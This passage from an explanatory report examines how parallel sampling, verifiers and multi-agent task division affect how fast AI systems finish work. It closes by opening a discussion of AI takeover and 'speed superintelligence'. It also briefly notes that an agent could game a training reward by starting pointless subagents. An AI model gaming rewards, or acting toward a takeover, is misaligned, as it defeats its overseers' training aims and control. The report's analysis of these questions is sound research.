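We also know about the work on HAWK and Bun because it succeeded. METR warns in its July note that reports of AI contributions to research favour successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Anthropic mentions smaller gains against several other algorithms, but not how many attempts found nothing. If Claude had worked for 60 hours on each of ten systems like HAWK and broken only one, the average time per success would be 600 hours.

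## Running many attempts at once to save time

An agent that fails three times out of four can still deliver early if nobody waits for one attempt to fail before starting the next. Parallel sampling means running several independent attempts at the same task at once and then choosing or combining the results. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

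$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

The billing agent needed 160 minutes on average when it retried in sequence. If the company instead starts ten of the agent's 30-minute runs at once, each with a 25% chance of success, there is a 94% chance that at least one produces a correct fix. A 10-minute automatic test can then run on all ten fixes in parallel, so the job finishes in 40 minutes, three times as fast as the expert's 120.

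A single reviewer has to check the ten fixes in turn, at 10 minutes each. A reviewer who stops at the first correct fix checks 3.8 on average and finishes about 68 minutes after the attempts began. These averages include the 6% of cases in which all ten fixes are wrong. Ten reviewers could bring the finish time back to 40 minutes, but together they would spend 100 minutes checking, nearly as long as the expert takes.

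The company also pays for ten runs, while retries in sequence would need four on average. At the standard price of Claude Fable 5.2, writing the tokens costs $36 instead of about $14. The next table assumes that the company starts a new batch whenever a whole batch fails:

| Runs at once | Chance of at least one success | Average time, automatic checks | Average time, one reviewer | Runs paid for on average |
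|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 160 min | 160 min | 4 |
| 2 | 44% | 91 min | 109 min | 4.6 |
| 4 | 68% | 59 min | 84 min | 5.9 |
| 10 | 94% | 42 min | 72 min | 10.6 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 40 min | 70 min | 20.1 |

Most of the time saved comes from the first few extra runs. With automatic checks, running four at once instead of one saves 101 minutes and adds about two runs to the total. Going from ten to twenty saves two minutes and adds almost ten runs. With a single reviewer, the average time never falls below 70 minutes, because the reviewer needs four checks on average to find a correct fix, however many fixes are waiting to be checked.

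Running attempts in parallel saves almost no time when reviewing the work takes much longer than doing it. On GDPval, GPT-5's average time with retries was 291 minutes, and running unlimited attempts at once would cut that by only 7 minutes if one person still had to review them one at a time.

Running many attempts also helps less when tasks vary in difficulty. On the earlier mix of tasks, half with a 45% success rate and half with 5%, ten runs solve nearly all of the easier tasks but only 40% of the harder ones. The overall figure is 70%, compared with 94% if every task had the average success rate of 25%.

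### Ways to pick a result

The simplest method, best-of-n, generates n attempts and keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. A verifier is a test, program, model or person that judges whether an attempt is correct. It can be a proof checker for mathematics in a formal language, and it is often a reward model (a model trained to score answers) for ordinary text.

Majority voting picks the most common final answer, so it needs no verifier. It works if wrong answers are scattered. If a model is right on 40% of its attempts and the other 60% all give different answers, the correct answer wins. If half of the attempts give the same wrong answer, extra votes make that answer more certain to win. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, nine votes raise a 60% success rate to 73%, but lower a 40% rate to 27%.

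Voting also works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. Ten working fixes for the billing program would probably all have different code, so each would get one vote.

Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that taking a vote across all attempts means waiting for the slowest one. Suppose each billing run is equally likely to take 20 or 40 minutes. Among ten runs, at least one will almost certainly take 20 minutes and at least one 40. A company that used the first run to finish would therefore halve the wait, provided that quick runs are as likely to be correct as slow ones.

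### Early experiments with thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

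If every issue had the same 15.9% chance, five independent attempts would have solved 58%. They actually solved about 30%, because the model almost always failed on many issues. Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often follows a much flatter curve:

$$c \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

Here a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. A curve through the results for one and 250 attempts predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the measured figure. On the same curve, reaching 80% would take about 24,000 attempts.

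Many attempts with a weak model can be better value than one attempt with a stronger model. Running DeepSeek five times per issue cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark, while running GPT-4o once per issue cost $39 and solved only 24% of the issues. The experiment didn't measure time, but the attempts were independent and could all have run at once.

The software issues came with tests that could identify a correct fix. The competition mathematics problems had no such tests, so picking out the right answer was much harder. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of problems that a small Llama model solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the best improvement from selecting answers by voting or with a reward model was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting selects the most common answer, so it misses a correct answer that turns up only once in a thousand attempts.

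Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared independent attempts with revisions. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to improve its own earlier answers, and revising in sequence worked slightly better than making the same number of attempts in parallel. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, perhaps because the first answer was already nearly right. A mixture of revisions and parallel attempts worked best on harder questions, since a fresh attempt may try a different approach. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched the performance of ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the attempts.

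Revising answers in sequence is less attractive when time is short. If each answer takes 20 seconds, 64 revisions in sequence take 21 minutes, while 64 parallel attempts could finish in about 20 seconds. The revising model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among its versions.

### Stopping at the first finished answers

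Reasoning models often write short chains when they are right and long ones when they are lost. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four open models answer each question 20 times and compared the shortest, a random and the longest chain. These are the averages on three mathematics contests:

| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
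|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 7,083 tokens, 63.4% correct | 12,270 tokens, 47.7% | 19,098 tokens, 28.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 5,791 tokens, 60.0% | 11,218 tokens, 55.5% | 19,233 tokens, 37.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 10,109 tokens, 71.1% | 14,685 tokens, 68.9% | 21,867 tokens, 56.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | 12,750 tokens, 83.3% | 18,954 tokens, 78.2% | 24,615 tokens, 58.9% |

Hassid and colleagues proposed a method called short-m@k, which starts k reasoning chains at once, stops them all as soon as m have finished, and takes a majority vote among those m. When Nemotron ran five chains, using only the first to finish took almost 50% less time than a vote among all five and was about 1.5 points more accurate. With nine chains, it was over 55% faster than the full vote and about equally accurate. Waiting for three chains to finish is slower than using only the first, but more reliable. With five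 chains from R1-Distill, waiting for three was still 33% faster than a full vote and more accurate.

Running more chains in parallel makes it more likely that at least one is very long and at least one is short. This slows a full vote, which waits for every chain to finish, and speeds up short-1@k, which uses the first chain to finish.

The comparison holds only between attempts at the same question. The models needed up to 2.9 times as many tokens for the hardest third of questions as for the easiest third, so cutting every reasoning chain off early would make them fail the hard ones.

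The advantage also doesn't carry over reliably to agents. Lee and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each task and chose the run with the fewest tool calls. On BrowseComp, a set of factual questions that need extensive web searching, this raised the score of GLM-4.7-Flash, a small Chinese model, from 27% to 41%. On difficult medical questions with long written answers, it lowered the score of another model, MiniMax-M2.5, from 9.7 to 5.3. An agent may stop early because it found the answer quickly or because it did too little research.

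### Parallel drafts followed by refinement

Independent attempts can't use what the others discover. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, tested a compromise called Parallel-Distill-Refine. The model writes, say, 16 drafts at once, then condenses them into a short summary or picks out the best few. It uses that material to write eight new drafts, then four, and finally a single answer.

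On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, revising one answer over 17 rounds scored 90.4%, and a method using parallel drafts scored 90.6%. Both used 442,000 tokens in total, but with parallel drafts only 172,000 of those were on the path leading to the final answer. At 75 tokens per second, the parallel method would take 38 minutes and the repeated revisions 98.

These minutes are rough estimates. The count includes text that the model reads, and reading takes far less time than writing. It also leaves out drafts that don't lead to the final answer, although a round can't end until its slowest draft is finished.

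Bad drafts can make the next round's answers worse. When Madaan and colleagues deliberately passed on only wrong drafts, accuracy fell sharply. It fell more for OpenAI's o3-mini than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably because o3-mini was worse at noticing the errors.

*Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) gives times for a similar trade-off. On problems from another mathematics contest, a vote among 128 independent answers took 366 seconds, a method that learns from earlier attempts between rounds took 1,201 seconds, and repeated self-refinement took 1,382 seconds. The delay is acceptable in the paper because the aim is to get more out of a limited number of chips, but voting is the fastest option when there are chips to spare.

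### Times on real hardware

Several attempts can share a chip, just as several users can, so extra attempts can add almost no time. In an example from *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model with 32 billion parameters has 64 GB of weights, while the stored context of a 1,024-token attempt takes up 0.25 GB. A second attempt therefore adds about 0.4% to the data the chip has to read for each pass.

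They measured the effect on 500 mathematics problems with a 32-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Token limit per chain | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 2,048 | 158 s | 83.4% |
| One chain | 8,192 | 420 s | 85.4% |
| Several chains and a vote | 2,048 | 159 s | 86.2% |
| Several chains, a vote and speculative decoding | 2,048 | 96 s | 85.9% |
| Several chains, a vote and speculative decoding | 4,096 | 179 s | 91.7% |

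In one comparison, several short reasoning chains run in parallel were slightly more accurate than a single chain with four times the length limit, and took 38% as long. In another, parallel chains matched the accuracy of a single longer chain and finished 1.6 times as fast, but used nine times as many tokens, so the token count would have been a misleading measure of time.

Running more chains at once adds little delay only while the chip has capacity to spare. Up to 16 chains added almost no delay, but at 64 the stored contexts began to slow the model down. Wang and colleagues also warn that on large servers handling hundreds or thousands of requests at once, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so extra tokens add time. A customer of a big provider may not notice the delay, since the provider can spread ten requests over different machines, but still pays for all ten.

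Running many attempts at once on a single chip can make the wait much longer than for one attempt. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a small Qwen model on AIME 2025 problems. A single attempt took 145 seconds and got 81.3% right, while a vote among 64 parallel attempts took 1,430 seconds and got 86.7%. Running the 64 attempts one after another would have taken about two and a half hours, so running them in parallel saved a lot of time, but the user still waited about ten times as long as for a single answer.

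Part of the delay was waiting. As the chains grew, their stored contexts filled the chip's memory, and the software had to suspend some chains until others finished. On one problem, this waiting took up about 40% of the time.

Liang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a chain will end in a correct answer. Whenever the memory fills up, their system drops the chain with the lowest score. This cut the time from 1,430 to 675 seconds and raised accuracy to 88.3%. Across their tests, the system took 45 to 70% less time on average than a full vote.

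### One long chain or many short ones

Researchers disagree about whether one long chain of reasoning or many short ones run in parallel does better with the same total number of tokens. *L1* (2025), a study of models trained to control the length of their reasoning, found that parallel chains almost always did worse. *Let Me Think!* (2025) found that one long chain always did better on tasks that involve searching a graph, a network of connected points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 on tasks carried out over many turns. Taking a vote among quick answers helped only a little, while letting the model reason for the same number of tokens helped a lot.

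Other results favour short chains. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens per question, parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than a single chain prolonged by repeatedly telling the model to think more. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better on AIME 2025 with a vote among independent attempts than with a series of answers that each built on the last.

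*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, based partly on the same contest. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In one of the paper's comparisons, seven ways of combining six chains scored between 53.3% and 60%, a difference of two problems, which is too small to settle much.

The studies also differ in what they call a long chain. A model that keeps reasoning because it hasn't solved the problem yet may need every token. But if researchers make it continue after it has an answer, it may abandon a correct one. Some problems also need a long series of dependent steps. If a solution takes 10,000 tokens, eight chains of 2,000 will all stop too early, so voting among them won't help.

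Equal token budgets are the wrong comparison when completion time matters. At 75 tokens per second, one chain of 16,000 tokens takes 213 seconds. Eight parallel chains of 2,000 tokens each use the same total but take 27 seconds if they don't slow each other down. The eight chains can be less accurate than the finished long chain and still give a better answer than the long chain would if stopped after half a minute. Parallel sampling takes at least as long as generating the shortest chain that solves the problem.

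### Attempts that make the same mistake

Copies of a model share its blind spots, so ten attempts provide less information than ten independent ones. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts, N votes are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N - 1)\rho}$$

independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. Even an infinite number would count as only 3.3. The paper tried to make errors more varied by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases, but found that a stronger model mattered far more.

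The correlation can be much higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same small model, so 30 answers were worth only 1.1 independent answers. The correlation was 0.591 between single answers from different models. By the same formula, one answer from each of 30 different models would be worth about 1.7 independent answers.

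Mixing models can even lower the score. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model alone got 90.5%. When several models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

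Repeated runs of a single model can also make the same mistakes. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three Gemini runs scored 77.4 on questions about video clips, slightly below the 78.5 of a single call. The runs misread the same scenes in the same way. *EGSS* (2026) reports that software agents can also converge on one plausible but incorrect fix. When GPT-6 Astra repeated a set of desktop tasks, its failures were mostly on the same tasks each time.

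### How weak verifiers limit the gain

With a perfect verifier, a single correct attempt is enough, whatever the others do. Most verifiers also accept some wrong answers. If a verifier accepts a share T of correct attempts and a share F of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted attempt is actually correct is

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1 - p)F}$$

Suppose the billing program's tests accept every correct fix and 10% of wrong ones. If 25% of runs produce a correct fix, an accepted fix is correct 77% of the time. With a hundred runs, at least one fix will almost certainly pass, but the chance that an accepted fix is correct stays at 77%. On the harder tasks, where only 5% of runs succeed, about two thirds of the accepted fixes are wrong.

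The formula comes from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which also shows that repeating a check can make accepted answers less likely to be right. In its example, 40% of the attempts are correct, and 60% of the wrong ones pass a check three times out of four. An answer accepted after a single check has a 56% chance of being right. Taking the majority of many checks lowers this to 50%, because those wrong answers then pass every time.

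More attempts also shift the errors towards harder tasks. Easy tasks pass early, so a task that first passes on the hundredth attempt is more likely to have passed by mistake. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this by having people recheck accepted answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) adds a penalty for wrong code that passes its tests, and finds that further attempts soon do more harm than good. Tests can also give different results for the same code, which Brown and colleagues found for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues.

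Better verification takes extra time. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) generated eight programs per contest problem, and at least one was correct on about 54% of problems. When a model judged each program once, it picked a correct one on 43% of problems, and eight judgments per program raised this to 48%. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that letting a model think longer about each step of a proof helped a lot, while taking several quick judgments hardly helped. A good check may therefore need a long chain of reasoning, which can start only once there is something to check.

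For agents, Lee and colleagues used another agent to check the work, which can search the full records of eight runs and combine what they found. On BrowseComp, at least one of GLM-4.7-Flash's eight runs was right 59% of the time. A vote among the runs scored 33%, choosing the run with the highest stated confidence scored 51%, and the checking agent scored 56%. Across all the tests, the checking agent added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, or a little under half the cost of one run, so the delay is small compared with starting again.

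If only an expert can check the results, producing more of them lengthens the wait for review. Teams in a short research exercise described in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) complained that AI gave them more material than they had time to evaluate. One remedy is to filter out bad attempts before a person sees them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a model looks for possible errors in a solution and then repeatedly checks whether each one is real. This cut the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by 46% compared with filtering by votes, while wrongly rejecting about 5% of valid solutions.

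If a filter removed the same share of the billing agent's wrong fixes, the reviewer would need about 2.6 checks on average instead of four. With plenty of parallel runs, the job would take 56 minutes plus filtering time, rather than 70 minutes.

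## Dividing one task among several agents

With automatic checks, the fix takes at least 40 minutes, no matter how many copies of the billing agent attempt the whole job. To finish sooner, the agents have to divide the job. For example, one could read the invoice code while another reads the tax tables.

Dividing a job also makes failures more damaging. If six agents each do a part, all six parts have to be right. If each part is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds only 74% of the time, although the agents may be able to redo just the part that failed.

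### The critical path and Amdahl's law

The critical path of a task is the longest chain of steps that must happen in order, and it sets the shortest possible completion time. Suppose that 12 minutes of the billing agent's 30-minute run can't be split, because the agent must reproduce the wrong charge before looking for the cause, and write a fix before testing it. The other 18 minutes are work that several agents could share, such as reading different files. Six agents would finish in 12 + 18/6 = 15 minutes, and no number of agents could finish in less than 12.

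This calculation is known as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper by the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If a share s of the work can't be split, N workers speed up the job by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/N}$$

For the billing job, s is 0.4, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5. Relative to the expert's 120 minutes, the speed ratio is 4 for one agent and 8 for six agents, and would be 10 for an unlimited number.

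The law assumes that the parts are equal and that coordination is free. If one of the six parts takes 6 minutes instead of 3, the job takes 18 minutes and the other agents sit idle while they wait for it. A lead agent also has to brief the workers and combine their results. Suppose this takes half a minute per worker, one worker after another:

| Agents sharing the work | Time, free coordination | Time, half a minute per agent |
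|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 min | 30 min (nothing to coordinate) |
| 2 | 21 min | 22 min |
| 6 | 15 min | 18 min |
| 18 | 13 min | 22 min |
| 36 | 12.5 min | 30.5 min |

Six agents are now the best choice, and 36 are slower than one.

Amdahl's law also assumes the size of the job is fixed. If the billing program had ten times as much code to read, one agent would need 12 + 180 = 192 minutes, while 60 agents would need 12 + 3 = 15 minutes with no time spent on coordination. The 60 agents would be nearly 13 times as fast because only the work that can be shared has grown.

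How much of a job can be split among agents depends partly on how people set it up. In one experiment at Anthropic, sixteen Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into a form a computer can run. When they tried to get it to compile the Linux operating system, all sixteen hit the same first bug, and their fixes conflicted. More agents helped only once each had its own set of files to get working.

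### Models that learn to split their reasoning

A single model can divide its own chain of reasoning. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 2, 3, 5 and 7 to make 28 with 7 × 2 × (5 − 3).

At any point, the model can write a "spawn" command with a short message for each of several child threads. The children are copies of the same model that search in parallel, and each receives only its own message. When a child finishes, it writes a "join" command and returns any solution it found. The main thread waits for all the children, then continues without reading their failed searches.

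Pan and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 500,000 examples from a conventional puzzle-solving program, then used reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers. With about 5 seconds per puzzle, the model that split its work among several threads solved 75.2%, while a similar model with a single chain of reasoning solved 57.3%. The splitting model also had more hardware, with its main thread on one chip and its child threads on seven others.

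Pan and colleagues also compared the methods by total tokens written. At 20,000 tokens per puzzle, the splitting model solved 80.1%, while a vote among seven single chains solved 66.6%. Below about 4,000 tokens, the splitting model did worse than a single chain because it used some of its tokens to manage the threads.

Reinforcement learning raised the splitting model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, and its average number of children from 6.1 to 8.2. The gain apparently came from searching more, not from dividing the work more cleverly. When Pan and colleagues made the model use the maximum of ten children, it solved 83.2% before this training and 83.3% after.

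Countdown is also unusually easy to divide, because each group of possible sums can be searched separately. The model had 228 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and had never learned ordinary language. The experiment shows that a model can learn to split a search, but it gives little evidence of how well a large model would split a messy professional task.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a similar idea for full-size agents. In its *Kimi K2.5* (2026) report, a lead agent decides how to divide a task, starts subagents and combines their results. Moonshot trained only the lead agent, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which subagent made the mistake.

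The lead agent's reward has three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term measures how well the system did the task. The first rewards starting subagents, since a lead agent without this incentive tends to do everything itself. But an agent could earn that reward by starting many pointless subagents, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only the last term remains by the end of training.

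Moonshot also limits how long a run may be, and it measures length by the critical path. In each stage, it counts the lead agent's steps and those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t} \left( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \right)$$

If the lead agent takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps, although the agents take 53 in total. Adding a fourth subagent for another short subtask does not change the count. Splitting the 30-step subtask into two of 15 steps lowers it to 16. Counting steps this way therefore favors splitting the longest subtask over starting as many subagents as possible.

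According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot hasn't published enough detail about the data and methods for anyone to reproduce this training. Others therefore can't yet check how much each part of it contributes.

### Time saved in web research

Moonshot tested the swarm on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires gathering many facts from many sources. The swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single K2.5 agent working sequentially. The advantage grew with the target score, since higher scores take more searching, which the swarm can divide among its agents. The swarm took 0.6 units of time to reach a score of 30%, compared with 1.8 for the single agent, and 1.6 units to reach 70%, compared with over 7.

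The swarm's time rose 2.7-fold, although Moonshot describes it as nearly constant. The company gives these times relative to a common baseline rather than in minutes, so they can't be compared with the time a person would take.

According to Kimi's announcement, the swarm can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls. If it was using 100 subagents when it ran 4.5 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that about a fifth of the job either couldn't be split or was spent on coordination. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* lists a higher limit of 300 subagents for the later K2.6 model but the same speedup of 3 to 4.5 times. The company may have reused the old figure, but if the figure is current, tripling the maximum size of the swarm didn't make it any faster on large searches.

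The swarm was also more accurate, though perhaps not because its agents worked in parallel. On BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, the swarm scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. But the single agent scored 74.9% when the software cleared its old history to make room for new material. Each subagent gets the same benefit by starting with an empty history, which probably explains most of the difference.

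Anthropic used a different baseline, comparing its research tool with an earlier version of the same tool. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, describes a lead Claude agent that plans the research, sends out subagents to search, and decides from their findings whether to send more. To make the tool faster, Anthropic had the lead agent start three to five subagents at once instead of one after another, and had each subagent use three or more tools at once. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that these changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

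A 90% cut in time makes the system ten times as fast, which is plausible because five subagents with three tools each could in theory do 15 things at once. But this speedup is relative to the same agents working one at a time. A single agent might have been faster than that, since it wouldn't have had to write briefings or search for the same thing twice.

Dividing a task among agents could add substantial work. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or 3.75 times as many as the single agent. If five subagents split those tokens evenly, each would use three quarters as many as the single agent. The team would then finish only 1.3 times as fast as the single agent, even if the lead agent took no time. This is only a rough illustration, because people probably give harder questions to the team,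 and many of the tokens are text that the agents read quickly.

In Anthropic's clearest success, a team of agents divided up the work of finding every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers, while a single agent got stuck in slow searches and failed. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Some of this advantage probably comes from using more tokens, since Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp.

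Some early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for a simple question, and subagents distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic also saved time without adding more agents. It had an agent try out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description. Other agents using the new description then finished their tasks in 40% less time because they made fewer mistakes.

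Running more agents at once doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models manage a team of subagents. It records the average number of subagents at work and a "parallelism gain", the time all the steps would take in sequence divided by the time they actually took. Kimi K2.5 had the most subagents at work, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Subagents count as busy even when they repeat each other's work or wait for each other, which doesn't help finish the task sooner. Like Anthropic's 90%, this gain compares a team with itself, so it doesn't show whether one agent would have been faster.

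In mid-2025, Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating with each other in real time. The Bun translation a year later kept up to 64 agents busy, but translating hundreds of existing files is much easier to divide than most coding jobs.

### A search by 950 agents

Some searches divide easily among hundreds of agents. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents worked over 21 hours, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. An agent can examine one stretch of DNA without knowing what the others have found, so a search like this has a short critical path.

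If all 950 agents worked the whole time, they put in almost 20,000 hours in total, about ten years of full-time work for one person. This total measures throughput, and a large enough team of biologists could also divide the search.

The agents noticed a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, not a new DNA sequence. Anthropic compared the pattern's layout to CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Whether the pattern was new is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says a team there had already found it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).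 Anthropic denies learning of the pattern that way.

Dividing the four years by the agents' 21 hours would give a meaningless ratio, as with HAWK's two years of expert review. Nobody yet knows what the system does. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out its function. Working out the function takes laboratory experiments, which people carry out at Anthropic's lab. The results of one experiment often determine the next. If the experiments took six months, making the 21-hour search instant would shorten the project by less than a day.

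### Problems that may need serial steps

Experiments take time because cells grow slowly and machines need to run. Some purely mathematical problems may also have a long sequence of steps that must be done in order, however the work is organised. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare easy and hard sudoku puzzles in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different squares at the same time. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so the solver has to work through them in order. Many easy puzzles may need as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra workers speed up only the easy ones.

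Liu and colleagues define this precisely using circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is its critical path. A problem counts as parallel if circuits can solve it for inputs of size N with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of N, and the depth no faster than a fixed power of log N. For a million inputs, log N is about 20 in base 2, so a depth of (log N)² would be about 400 steps instead of a million. Problems that no such circuits can solve are inherently serial.

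The paper assumes, as most specialists believe, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial. One example is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row is on or off, and eight simple rules determine its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Earlier researchers showed that this system can carry out any computation. If the assumption is right, there is no general shortcut for predicting a distant row, and the computer has to work out the rows in between.

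Liu and colleagues construct decision problems and prove that even choosing a nearly optimal action in them requires serial computation. They also prove that if each pass of a diffusion model has a fixed depth, the model gains almost no serial depth from repeated passes, even infinitely many. This matters because diffusion language models are among the fastest at writing text. However, the second proof covers only well-trained models and answers of a fixed size, so it may not apply to a diffusion model that writes out a long chain of reasoning.

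Liu and colleagues hypothesize that mathematical questions are inherently serial. They point out that a word problem can be drawn as a network of sums in which each result feeds into the next, and that evaluating such networks is thought to be inherently serial in general. They also acknowledge that a problem can be serial in the worst case even if most of the examples people care about are easy to split, and that a parallel method may find an approximate answer that is good enough.

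These limits would apply even to agents that cooperate perfectly. They would also apply to people, so on a truly serial problem the speed ratio between agents and people depends on how fast each completes a step.

*Let Me Think!* studies whether many short chains of thought that can't communicate can replace one long chain. The model gets a list of connections between numbered points, which form two separate networks, and has to decide which of two end points is connected to the starting point. The paper proves that a model of fixed depth can solve this with one sufficiently long chain. It also proves that a vote among chains of constant length does hardly better than a coin toss, unless the number of chains grows faster than any power of the number of points. The result about voting relies on an unproven assumption about circuits.

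For longer chains, the paper replaces the language model with a simple explorer that can look up the neighbours of one point at a time. If the two networks are plain paths of 100 connections each, an explorer with 99 lookups always gets the right answer, but one with 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time. Voting among a million explorers with 49 or fewer lookups each can't improve on this, because none of them has any information about the answer.

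The second example is a path with 20 forks. Each fork offers a short route of 10 steps and a long one of 20, which look the same at first. The shortest path has 200 steps. An explorer with only 200 lookups has to guess right at every fork, which happens about once in a million tries. With somewhat more than 400 lookups, it almost always succeeds. Parallel attempts can replace serial steps here, but the number of attempts needed doubles with every fork.

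Small models trained on similar networks behaved much like these explorers. With five forks, a model trained to search and backtrack always found a valid path, while one trained on examples of shortest paths never did. Three open models with 32 billion parameters needed about a thousand tokens before they did noticeably better than chance, and voting helped only after that point. Hassid and colleagues found short chains more accurate than long ones on the same question, perhaps because the short chains, like explorers that finish quickly, happened to avoid the wrong turns.

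A shallow circuit can solve the kind of connection problem used in *Let Me Think!*, so the problem counts as parallel by Liu and colleagues' definition. On a path of 1,024 connections, cooperating agents could finish in about ten rounds by joining neighbouring pieces in pairs, which doubles the length of the pieces each round. The short chains fail because they work alone, so their failure doesn't show that the task is impossible to divide. Agents that share partial results, as Kimi's subagents do through their leader, might succeed.

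Most real jobs aren't circuits or mazes, and neither paper shows how much of a job such as the billing repair is serial. But they show how much extra work it takes to get around a dependency by guessing. In the earlier research project, for example, each of the five three-hour training runs was designed from the results of the last. If every run has three possible outcomes, a team could start all the possible follow-ups at once instead of waiting. That would cut the training time from 15 hours to three, but it would take 121 runs instead of five.

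## What completion times mean for arguments about AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over society and people would be unable to regain it. Several well-known accounts of powerful future AI assume that it will think much faster than people, in which case people trying to stop a takeover might always respond too late. But AI systems finish some tasks in a small fraction of an expert's time and take far longer than a person on others, so this argument depends heavily on what the accounts mean by speed.

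### What the authors mean by speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "speed superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, *Speed superintelligence*, paraphrases Bostrom's definition as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The definition concerns how fast a system finishes mental work, such as a proof or a plan, so a model that writes ten times as fast as a person thinks but needs ten times as many words would not qualify.

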